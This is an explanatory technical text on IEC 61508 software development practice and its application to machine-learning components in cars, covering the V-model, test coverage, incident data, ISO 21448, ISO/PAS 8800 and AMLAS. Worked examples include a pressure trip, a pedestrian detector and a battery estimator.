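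A requirement can also specify the wrong quantity. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available. A review by people who know the plant is the main chance of catching such a mistake.

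Next, engineers plan how to validate the trip before anyone designs it. The CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a checklist for assessors of IEC 61508 software, also puts validation planning at this early stage. Testers who write down the expected result at this stage have to take it from the requirement, whereas later they might be tempted to take it from what the program does.

The architecture divides the requirement among the parts. Designers might allow 0.2 seconds for the sensor, 0.3 for the controller and 1.3 for the valve, leaving 0.2 spare. If these shares were not written down, each of the three suppliers could know the two-second limit and still use most of it. The architecture also defines the interfaces. For example, it states that the sensor reports pressure in hundredths of a bar, so that programmers do not assume another unit.

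Suppose the controller reads the pressure every 100 milliseconds, and one module, a part of the program that programmers can write and test separately, decides whether to trip. The designer makes the module wait for two high readings in a row so that it ignores electrical noise. If the pressure passes the limit just after a reading, the second high reading comes 200 milliseconds later. Processing adds 50 milliseconds, which still keeps the controller within its share of the allowed time. If the designer had considered only noise, the module might have required ten readings, and the whole trip would have taken up to 2.55 seconds. A reviewer who compares the module design with the architecture can catch this mistake before anyone writes the code.

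At the bottom of the V, the programmer may write the comparison the wrong way round or forget to reset the count of high readings after a normal one. Coding rules and code review should prevent or find these mistakes. The module test then runs the code on sequences of readings. One high reading followed by a normal one must leave the valve open, and two high readings in a row must close it. The expected results come from the module design, so this test exposes mistakes in the code but not in the design.

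For the integration test, engineers connect the program to the real controller, sensor and valve, apply a high-pressure signal and time the response. They may find that the sensor reports kilopascals or that the processor is slower than the designers assumed. Validation, at the top of the right arm, compares the complete installed system with the safety requirement. The valve must now close against the real flow in the plant, which may slow it down.

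Ladkin objects that the lifecycle diagram in IEC 61508 has only one hazard analysis, near the start, although every later step can bring new hazards. For a level crossing, analysts can foresee from the requirements alone that a barrier might stay up as a train approaches. They cannot ask what happens if the cable between the train sensors and the processor breaks until a designer has put the two in different places. Choosing a compiler brings in its known weaknesses. The text of the standard provides for further analyses only as something that "may be necessary", but Ladkin considers them inevitable. In the trip, for instance, the noise filter can cause late closing, a hazard that nobody could have found in the original requirement.

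### The technique tables

The standard covers more than 80 methods for programming and testing software. Its tables list techniques for each step, with a grade for each SIL: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way (–) or positively not recommended (NR). These are some of the grades in the 2010 edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
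| Semi-formal methods for safety requirements | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for safety requirements | – | R | R | HR |
| Restricted subset of a programming language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Static analysis of the code | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that run every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that run every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that achieve MC/DC (explained below) | R | R | R | HR |
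| Validating the complete system again after a change | – | R | HR | HR |
| Software that reorganises itself after a fault | – | NR | NR | NR |

Developers can depart from the tables. According to guidance that Omron reproduces, they may omit even a highly recommended hardware technique if they document the reason. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), an industry guide, allows alternative software methods that meet the spirit of the standard, but the assessor must check that these suit the SIL. For example, if testers cannot provoke the memory fault that one branch of a SIL 3 program handles, the developers can argue that two people inspected that branch line by line instead of running it.

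A team can also apply a listed technique carelessly, so an annex to the 2010 edition describes three levels of rigour, which the 61508 Association uses in its guide. Level R1 has limited or no objective criteria for accepting the result, as when testers choose their tests by judgement. R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a coverage figure. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the software has the required property, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available level for SIL 4. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, had asked that assessors be able to determine compliance objectively, but the annex hardly provides for that at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

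All this work supports a claim of systematic capability. To claim grade 3 for the trip's controller, the manufacturer shows an assessor which techniques the team used at each step, how strictly it used them, and why any omission is acceptable. The evidence includes reviews, test results and records of changes, but not a calculated software failure rate. The manufacturer also supplies a safety manual that states the only conditions of use under which the claim holds. Designers can then use the controller in a SIL 3 trip if the trip also meets the hardware requirements.

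### Specifying and tracing requirements

Semi-formal methods replace some of the sentences in a specification with diagrams or tables whose layout makes gaps visible. Suppose the trip has three states (running, tripped and bypassed for maintenance) and four events (high pressure, normal pressure, reset button and sensor failure). A table of states against events has 12 cells, and engineers must fill in every one. To fill in the cell for "tripped" and "reset button", they have to decide whether the valve may reopen while the pressure is still high.

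Formal methods use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, so that people or programs can prove statements about it. With the pressure *p* in bar and time in seconds, the requirement on the trip might be that, for every time *t*,

$$p(t) > 12 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{valve closed at } t+2$$

An engineer who tries to prove that the module design satisfies this will fail. A pressure peak of 50 milliseconds can cause at most one high reading, and the module waits for two. If such short peaks are harmless, the engineers can change the requirement to

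$$\big(p(u) > 12 \ \text{ for every } u \text{ from } t \text{ to } t+0.2\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{valve closed at } t+2$$

Any period of 0.2 seconds includes at least two readings, so the design can meet this version. The English sentence did not mention short peaks.

If a table entry recommends "formal methods" without further detail, a team could satisfy it by writing its specification in a formal notation and proving nothing about it. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on the standard, warns that following the recommendation does not in itself assure quality. The IEC's separate technical specification on mathematical and logical techniques, published in August 2024, is more specific and includes a table of the properties that each technique can assure.

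Traceability means recording which requirement led to which piece of design, code and test. Engineers give the two-second requirement a number and link it to the three time shares, the modules and the tests. They can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. If the plant later buys a slower valve, they can follow the links to the time share it exceeds. But a link only records someone's belief that the code implements the requirement, so a reviewer still has to check whether it does.

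### Coding rules and static analysis

Some coding rules keep a program simple, while others prevent specific mistakes. In the language C, a single equals sign stores a value and a double one compares two values. A programmer who types `if (bypass = 1)` switches the bypass on instead of checking whether it is on. MISRA C advises against using the result of an assignment in this way, and a checking tool can find every case. The tables also highly recommend strongly typed languages at every SIL. These languages let programmers declare bar and kilopascals as different types, and the compiler then rejects code that compares a reading in one with a limit in the other.

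Static analysis means examining a program without running it. A simple tool might look for variables that the program reads before assigning them a value. More powerful tools calculate the range of values each variable can take. If a sensor reading lies between 0 and 65,535 and the program multiplies it by 100,000, the result can reach about 6.6 billion, which does not fit into a 32-bit number. The tool reports the possible overflow even if no test has used such a high reading.

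The result depends on the ranges that engineers supply. A tool of this kind could have flagged the number conversion that destroyed the first Ariane 5, but not if the engineers had given it the flight values of Ariane 4.

A static analysis tool that must not miss any overflow has to report every one it cannot rule out, including many that can never happen. Someone must then check each report, and a long list of false alarms makes it easier to dismiss a real one. Static analysis also cannot detect that the pressure limit was set to 14 bar when it should have been 12, because either value is valid in the code.

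### Structural test coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Suppose the trip now has two sensors, and either of them must be able to close the valve unless a maintenance bypass is on:

`if (high1 or high2) and not bypass then close_valve`

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test with a high reading is enough here, because it runs both the decision and the command to close the valve. Branch coverage requires every decision to come out true at least once and false at least once, so testers need a second test in which the valve stays open.

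The strictest of the usual measures is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition in a decision, testers must show that it can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests achieve this for the trip:

| Test | Sensor 1 high | Sensor 2 high | Bypass on | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | closes |
| 2 | no | no | no | stays open |
| 3 | no | yes | no | closes |
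| 4 | yes | no | yes | stays open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in sensor 1, tests 2 and 3 only in sensor 2, and tests 1 and 4 only in the bypass. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

If the programmer had typed "and" between the sensors instead of "or", testers could achieve branch coverage with one test in which both sensors read high and one in which neither does, and the faulty program would pass both. MC/DC would also require them to change one sensor's reading while the other stayed high. The program would then wrongly leave the valve open, and the testers would discover the mistake.

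But if the programmer forgot sensor 2, three tests would achieve MC/DC on the remaining two conditions, and if sensor 2 read low in all three, the faulty program would pass. Coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests exercise, so it cannot reveal missing code. Testers should derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to find the code that those tests did not reach.

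DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only for software whose failure could be catastrophic. It remains unsettled whether the extra tests are worth their considerable cost. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (Graydon and Holloway, 2015), a NASA paper based on a workshop about evaluating safety standards, reports differing opinions and little public data on this question.

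### Confidence in tools and control of changes

A compiler translates the programmer's code into instructions for the processor, so a fault in the compiler can put an error into a program whose source code is correct. Reviewing the source will not find that error. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades tools by the damage they could do. A text editor is in the lowest class, T1, because nothing it produces becomes part of the running program without further checks. A coverage tool is T2, since it can hide a mistake but not create one. Compilers and code generators are T3, the class for which developers need the strongest evidence. ISO 26262 also considers how likely the developers are to notice a tool's error. If they test the compiled program thoroughly on the real processor, they need less confidence in the compiler.

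Developers can use a certified tool or argue that long use has shown an uncertified one to be reliable. Lüth explains that the second option is often unavailable because the earlier use must match the intended use, including the type of processor, and the users must have noticed every failure. Tools change so quickly that records meeting these conditions seldom exist.

The IEC's 1997 draft of the software part also requires control over changes to the program. Each request for a change must be documented, analysed for its impact, and approved or rejected. The developers must identify and keep every item that affects safety, including test results and tools, so that they can rebuild an earlier version exactly.

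If the plant's owner wants to raise the trip limit from 12 to 14 bar, for example, the impact analysis should include rechecking the process safety time. A runaway pump would burst the vessel two seconds after the pressure reached 14 bar, so a trip that takes two seconds would no longer have any margin.

### Competence and independent assessment

These methods work only if the people using them know what to look for. Under the 61508 Association's guide, a project must have competent reviewers throughout the lifecycle, and its safety plan should name who will review each document. Reviewers need to know more than the programming language. The reviewer of the noise filter, for example, has to know that the controller has only 0.3 seconds.

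The assessors must also be independent of the work they judge, because people easily overlook their own mistakes and a project manager may be under pressure to deliver. The assessor can be an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, and an independent department or organisation at SIL 3. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies to new or complex designs. At SIL 4, the assessor should be an independent organisation. Even a firm's own assessment group can count as an independent organisation if it has separate management and resources.

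Assessors may still disagree about what is good enough. The 61508 Association offers its guide as a collective interpretation, not just one assessor's preferences. Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors and suggest a survey to find out whether assessors interpret the same requirement alike.

### Where the mistakes arise

The best-known data on this come from the 34 incidents in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide that first appeared in 1995. It describes 12 of them in detail and summarises the other 22. The analysts assigned the primary cause of each incident to one phase of the lifecycle. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of incidents follow:

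| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together make up the 60% that Bell reported. The two incidents from installation and commissioning would raise the share to 65%.

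The study shows that mistakes in specifications and in later changes cause real incidents, but the share due to each is much less certain. The 34 incidents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share caused by specification mistakes could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. The shares are also uncertain because many incidents have several causes, and an analyst who knows how an incident ended can nearly always think of a requirement the specification should have included.

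The study also has no comparison group of systems that worked safely, so it cannot show how much a better specification would reduce the risk. It cannot show that IEC 61508 works either, because its analysis predates the standard. *Learning from incidents* describes how HSE hired a consortium led by the consultancy Adelard to begin work on a successor with more incidents. However, the 2003 edition kept the 1995 analysis unchanged, and HSE maintains that the findings remain valid. The same kinds of mistake plausibly still occur, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages in modern systems.

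Data on ordinary software point in a similar direction. Malm and colleagues cite an industry survey by Capers Jones in which average programs had 0.75 defects per function point at delivery, the best tenth had 0.13 and poor ones had 3.05. Most defects in the best programs came from the requirements, and Malm and colleagues conclude that good methods can keep coding mistakes under control. The data fit this conclusion but cannot prove it, because the survey grouped programs by quality rather than randomly assigning methods to teams.

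The standards may not give specification enough weight. The CASS checklist has four items on the safety requirements and 18 on design and development, although a single item can take months of work. Graydon and Holloway point out that DO-178C leaves safety analysis out of its scope. It takes requirements from an earlier analysis of the aircraft and addresses whether the software meets them, so software can satisfy every requirement and still be unsafe.

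### The dispute over rigour and failure rates

The technique tables become stricter as the target failure rate falls, but, as Carrone pointed out, following them does not guarantee that rate. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, cites Hamilton and Rees, who call inferring the rate from compliance a false safety argument. In their view, a developer may claim only to have followed the process for SIL 3 and produced the appropriate evidence. Redmill adds that this evidence does at least increase confidence in the software. Johnson, in the lecture slides *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the inference circular, because engineers who cannot measure the failure rate cannot measure whether the process succeeded either.

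Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, agrees that the link has no technical basis and tries to supply one by counting faults. Suppose a fault causes a failure *r* times per hour on average, and developers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives *T* hours of realistic testing is e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is r·e^(−rT). Faults that fail often will almost certainly be gone by then, and faults that hardly ever fail contribute little. The worst case lies between them, at *r* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(e*T*). For *N* faults, the failure rate λ therefore satisfies

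$$\lambda \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

where e is about 2.718. To guarantee SIL 1 in continuous operation, λ must not exceed 10⁻⁵ per hour. After 10,000 hours of testing, *N* can then be at most 0.27. In other words, before that testing begins, there must be at least a 73% chance that the program has no dangerous fault at all. For SIL 4 the chance must be 99.97%. Each higher SIL allows a tenth as many dangerous faults, which Bishop considers some justification for increasing rigour. How much each technique reduces the number is still unknown.

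Bishop then applied the formula to a real system of 200,000 lines of code, built with a SIL 1 process. Its developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous ones remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 allows at most one every 100,000 hours. Bishop argues that the true rate could be at most about ten times better than the worst case, which would still fall far short of SIL 1. The system ran for another 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and it met its own safety needs because other measures limited the consequences of failures.

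This is only one project, though Bishop calls its data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. It shows that following the tables is not always enough to reach the target rate. One reason is the size of the program, which the technique tables do not take into account. Bishop estimates that the same process applied to 10,000 lines would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, few enough for SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing.

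Better evidence would require a comparison of similar systems developed with and without a standard, or to different SILs. Graydon and Holloway explain why no convincing comparison exists. Serious accidents are too rare for their numbers to be usefully compared, and companies keep their defect records private and record defects in different ways. Experiments could test single techniques, but professional programmers rarely have time to take part, students may not be representative of professionals, and a technique may work only in combination with others.

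Graydon and Holloway are not convinced by aviation's good safety record, which defenders of the standards often cite, because companies careful enough to follow the standards might build safe aircraft anyway. Several participants in their workshop thought that the best teams would still produce safe software without any standard. Even if the particular techniques a standard requires had no link to a failure rate, the standard could help by keeping incompetent companies out of the market or by giving certifiers the power to insist on a safer design.

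Ladkin (2015) gives a more direct reply in *Standards and Reform*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Another member had proposed that standards include only procedures with empirical support. Ladkin answers that this test would also exclude risk analysis, since nobody has ever shown that it makes systems less prone to dangerous failures. This is an effective reply to the demand for experimental proof of every method. A review can clearly catch a filter that is too slow, and it would be foolish to stop reviewing designs until somebody had run a trial. But that reasoning only supports using the methods, not the numbers that people attach to them.

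Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose treating the meeting of a standard as grounds for confidence that the software has no faults. If assessors are justifiably 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault, they can be at least 90% confident that it will not fail dangerously because of one, however long it runs. The 90% would still depend on somebody's judgement of how well the development methods had worked, and Rushby and colleagues propose experiments to test the theory.

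## Applying development requirements to components that learn from data

Reviews and tests in the V-model compare what engineers have made with a specification of what it should do. Much of that specification does not exist for a component that learns from data.

### A pedestrian detector in the V-model

Suppose a car has to brake for pedestrians, and a neural network finds them in the camera's images. The safety requirement might be "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres". Like "close the valve within two seconds", this leaves questions open, such as whether it includes a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden by a parked van. Engineers could complete the valve's specification by answering its open questions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that a complete specification may be impossible for pedestrians, because rules can only partly define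 a human category like "pedestrian" and the rest of the definition has to come from examples.

Developers can write partial rules for recognising pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest that an upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. But this rule does not cover wheelchair users, and a program that applied it would need definitions of "arm" and "leg", which are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". They also suggest that an object 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall or more is very likely not a pedestrian. This rule excludes trucks but not shorter objects such as dustbins.

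Developers therefore train the network on example images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The National Academies describe this set of examples as the component's specification, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A rule such as "close the valve above 12 bar" covers every pressure, including those nobody has tried, but the examples specify the correct output only for the images in the set, so safety depends on the network responding sensibly to all other images. The examples can also be wrong. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, ignoring that person becomes part of the specification.

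Designers next divide the requirement among the parts. For the pressure trip, they could trace the two-second limit to the controller's 0.3 seconds and then to the two high readings in a row. For the detector, they can choose the number and type of layers, but training sets the weights. The requirement can therefore be traced only to the network as a whole, and nobody can tell an assessor which weights make the car brake for wheelchair users.

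At the bottom of the V, testers can achieve full coverage of the inference code, the program that runs the trained network, without learning anything about how well the network detects pedestrians. The code performs the same operations on every image, so one photograph of an empty road may be enough to run every statement. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would not change the coverage figure.

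Tests with labelled images reveal missed pedestrians, but ISO 26262 expects developers to correct every error they find. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW and its partners assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. It presents the expectation to correct every error as the standard's most significant constraint for automated driving. It gives the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. Intensive testing will always reveal violations. Developers can add the missed pedestrians to the training data, but tests on new images will then reveal others.

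Retraining also affects much more than the error it was meant to correct. Suppose the old network missed 40 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 30. The new network may detect 25 of those 40 but miss 15 that the old one detected, and some of those 15 may be children close to the car. Salay and colleagues add that training twice on the same data can produce different networks, because the training algorithm can arrive at different weights. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers cannot narrow down the impact of retraining and must revalidate the whole system each time.

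This also limits what developers can buy ready-made. They often take a general image network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for their own task. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning makes any earlier validation obsolete because it changes the weights. A manufacturer can supply a certified controller with its evidence, but the evidence for a general network no longer holds once the customer has fine-tuned it.

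### What the usual methods can still do

Much of the detector is ordinary engineering, and the usual methods still apply to it:

| Part of the detector | Methods that still apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Coding rules, static analysis, coverage | Whether the weights are right |
| Computer hardware | Failure rates, self-diagnosis, fault injection | Wrong answers on sound hardware |
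| Interfaces and timing | Interface tests, range checks, measurements of time and memory | Detections that are plausible but wrong |
| Training and evaluation tools | Analysis of possible tool errors, checks on their output | Gaps in the data |
| Versions and changes | Records of data, code, weights and tools | How a change affects the answers |

These methods can prevent serious mistakes. If a training tool attached each set of boxes to the wrong image, it would corrupt the entire specification. If the program in the car supplied red and blue in the opposite order from the training images, a well-trained network might perform badly, and an interface test could reveal the cause. ISO 26262 also calls for a test environment as close as possible to the real one, and Salay and Czarnecki expect this to matter even more for learned components. For example, a network trained with the camera at one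 height may depend on that height.

The IET recommends configuration management for everything that goes into the system, including data, third-party code and AI tools. If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, developers can use the configuration records to identify the data and code that produced the network, even if they cannot explain the failure.

### Salay and Czarnecki's assessments of ISO 26262

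The two papers by Salay and Czarnecki, the first written with Queiroz, were early attempts to work out how much of ISO 26262 would still apply to components that learn from data. Both address the standard's 2011 edition and were written before anyone had published a safety standard for machine learning in cars.

For the 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues reviewed the standard's 75 software techniques and reported in detail on the 34 for single units of software. They sorted these 34 by whether developers could apply them directly to a learned component, would need to adapt them, or could not apply them. Testing at boundary values applies directly because it doesn't depend on how the component was made. A walk-through, in which people follow a program step by step, would need adapting. The rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a network. About 40% of the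 34 techniques did not apply. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied directly, but mostly at the lower safety levels.

The 2018 report considers all 83 methods in its count and separates two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of a model that people can interpret. For each safety level *a*, Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

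where C(m) is 1 if method *m* remains usable and 0 if not, and R(m,a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They then averaged the scores over the four levels:

| Situation | Usable verification methods, such as reviews and analyses | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

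A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, and the report gives no score for that case. But a method that works despite both problems must also work when there is only one, so the scores can be no higher than 26% for verification and 52% for testing. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgement of each method, and they count methods rather than the faults those methods would find. They are reasonable evidence that reviewers lose more of their methods than testers do, but they do not measure how much safety is lost.

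In a 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki accept the use of machine learning in cars but propose a decision gate, at which developers must use ordinary programming for any requirement they can specify completely. For example, the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 metres" would go to programmers, who could meet it with lidar or radar. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, meeting this requirement may be enough for a car to avoid hitting people, but not if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

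Where machine learning is the only workable approach, developers would write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data. They would choose the most interpretable type of model that can perform the task, and check that it passed its tests for the right reasons. The 2017 paper also recommends rewriting techniques in terms of their purpose, so that the rule on variable names becomes a general requirement for clarity. It advises against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, leaving no separate modules to assess.

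Several of these ideas now appear in published documents. ISO 21448, which was still in preparation at the time, became a full standard in 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, followed in 2024 with detailed guidance on data. Meanwhile, research on driving has moved towards more complex models, including the end-to-end systems that Salay and colleagues wanted to discourage. Unlike the old approach, ISO/PAS 8800 does not distinguish its methods by safety level, as Werling and colleagues point out.

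### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers risks from functional insufficiencies, which can be performance limits, such as a camera's reduced view in fog, or gaps in the specification. Either leads to harm only under certain triggering conditions.

ISO 26262 assumes that the specified behaviour is safe and deals with departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If nobody has required an automated car to slow down for them, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, so the analysis produces no safety requirement. ISO 21448 exists to cover such cases.

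Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe its process as a loop. If engineers suspect that a low sun blinds the camera, they first ask what harm could follow and, if the risk is unreasonable, look for the conditions that trigger it. They may then change the function, perhaps by adding radar or reducing the speed at which the system operates. Next, they verify that the car copes with known hazardous situations. Finally, they search for unknown ones, for example by driving on real roads. They add any they find to the known situations and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

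The two standards can give different answers about the same event. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to the situation and how well people can control it. It labels hazards with low combined ratings QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality methods are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rating to a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In its example, the system wrongly offers to take over the steering while the car is on a similar road beside the motorway. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

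Abbaspour and colleagues rate severity and controllability at 2 out of 3 and exposure at 2 out of 4. That gives QM, and the official reasoning is that the driver is responsible for using the system only where it is allowed. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both rated above zero, however rare the situation is. The difference matters because the driver did not knowingly take over responsibility, and the system's own mistake made it seem safe to let go. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for their example that the risk is too high, but they do not estimate it.

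Werling and colleagues dispute the division between the standards. They argue that outside the car industry, a sensor that fails to recognise a person is a matter for functional safety, and that keeping two sets of analyses consistent takes effort and can leave gaps in responsibility. Bell's broad definition of systematic faults supports their view. The need for a separate standard seems to come as much from the narrow scope of ISO 26262 as from the new technology. Still, the split has helped in practice by making developers search for dangerous situations even when every requirement has been met.

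### Data requirements and ISO/PAS 8800

If examples serve as the specification, developers need requirements for the examples. Salay and Czarnecki ask that the data cover the range of possible inputs, with better coverage of riskier inputs.

Collecting images at random can leave too few examples of rare combinations of conditions. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and one image in 20 shows a rainy night. If the two are independent, a set of 100,000 pedestrians will contain about five wheelchair users on rainy nights. If developers keep a fifth of the data for testing, they can expect only one such case in the test set. A network that always failed in this case would have almost the same overall score as one that never did. Training makes the problem worse because it normally reduces the average error, which can mean more mistakes in rare cases in exchange for fewer in common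 ones.

The National Academies therefore suggest starting from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and specifying data for each. Developers first train on a small sample and plot how the error falls as they add data. If the error halves whenever the amount of data quadruples, reducing it from 4% to 0.5% takes 64 times as much data. Developers can then decide whether to pay for the data or to deal with the errors elsewhere in the car. A separate team should write its own data requirements and collect its own images for verification, because otherwise the tests would probably leave out anything the developers forgot, such as wheelchairs.

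ISO/PAS 8800 places these activities in a lifecycle that extends the V-model of ISO 26262, as described in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Developers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's. They link each one in both directions to requirements for the data, and analyse the data set for gaps that could affect safety. They then train the model, verify it on its own and validate it in the vehicle. If the model cannot meet a requirement, they may change the vehicle's design, for example by restricting the conditions in which the function operates.

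The detector's requirement to "detect every pedestrian" could become a maximum miss rate for each combination of distance, lighting and posture, with a minimum number of images for each. Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the system that recognises whether a car is on a permitted road. These include at least 99% correct answers in normal day and night driving, and no more than one wrong answer in ten hours.

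These two figures are inconsistent. The system must make at least five updates a second to its confidence that the road is permitted, which gives at least 180,000 answers in ten hours. If 1% were wrong, there would be at least 1,800 errors instead of one. Perhaps the figures count different things, but the requirement includes no explanation. Abbaspour and colleagues present their list as a proof of concept, and it shows how to turn a vague aim into something testers can measure. It also shows that a precise number in a requirement need not come from a calculation of risk.

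The lifecycle continues after the car is on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 requires monitoring in operation, a procedure for responding to unacceptable risks, and new approval for any modified AI system before release. Werling and colleagues describe, for example, a team that examines every emergency manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock and can shut the function down on stretches of road where these manoeuvres cluster.

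Monitoring and change control create conflicting demands. New kinds of vehicle and clothing keep appearing on the road, so the National Academies want developers to collect data on them and retrain their networks. But each retrained network must be validated from the beginning. Developers who retrain often therefore spend more on validation or are tempted to do less of it, but waiting longer to retrain leaves known weaknesses in service.

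### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It matters particularly for learned components because developers cannot simply point to a table of accepted techniques. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers build the argument throughout the whole lifecycle, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025).

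AMLAS, published by researchers at the University of York in 2021, is a method for producing such a case for a machine-learning component. The first of its six stages defines the scope, and the other five cover the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the complete system. Developers write an argument for each of those five and produce 34 documents and other items as evidence. They keep separate data sets for training, for checking progress during development, and for verification. The verification data must not influence training.

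Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that makes emergency stops for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They published both the system and its safety case, and they believe this was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. The safety case became large even though they chose a very limited set of driving conditions.

One lesson was that an object detector's miss rate depends on the threshold used to score it. Testers usually divide the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. If the predicted box has the right size but is half its width too far to the left, the result is one third. This counts as a missed pedestrian with a threshold of 0.5, but as a detection with a threshold of 0.3. The car might brake in time in either case, so a miss rate means little until somebody has justified the threshold.

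Setting the formula for choosing between trained models was also a safety decision, because one model might miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often, which can cause rear-end collisions. Borg and colleagues advise the whole team to agree on this trade-off. The simulator's images without pedestrians were also of limited value as examples. Real streets presumably contain many more things that a network could mistake for a person.

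Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for SMIRK within the simulator. Their work shows that a team can complete an AMLAS case and that doing so reveals hidden decisions, but it does not show that a car built this way would hit fewer people.

### A battery estimator as a case study

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examined a simpler component, which estimates the state of charge of a car's battery (the share of its capacity that remains). If the estimate is too low, the charger may continue after the battery is full. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst hazard they consider, release gas into the passenger compartment.

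The estimator is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of readings. Every 300 time steps, it produces an estimate from the voltage, current and temperature during those steps. Skoglund and colleagues pair it with a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to overheating. ISO 26262 covers the monitor and everything else that is not a trained model, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network.

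The monitor cannot intervene in every kind of failure, so some safety requirements still apply to the network. To find them, Skoglund and colleagues went through the sensor checks in ISO 26262 and assigned each to the monitor or the network. Among other things, the network must cope with readings outside the valid range and with signals that freeze at a plausible value.

They then tested how the network responds to faulty inputs, using an existing model and public data from discharging a battery at 25 °C. The computer stores each input as a 64-bit number. In each experiment, they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge and compared the estimates with those from the original data. They left out the first two bits of each input because faults there could have crashed the program. Testing the other 62 bits of the three inputs at both values gave 372 cases.

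The largest errors came from the bits that set a number's scale. The inputs all lie between 0 and 1. If the voltage input is 0.4, a fault that holds the eleventh bit at 1 multiplies it by four, giving 1.6. If the input is 0.8, that bit is already 1 and the fault has no effect. The fault therefore disturbed the estimates only below about 44% charge, when the voltage input had fallen below 0.5, so a test on a full battery would not have revealed it.

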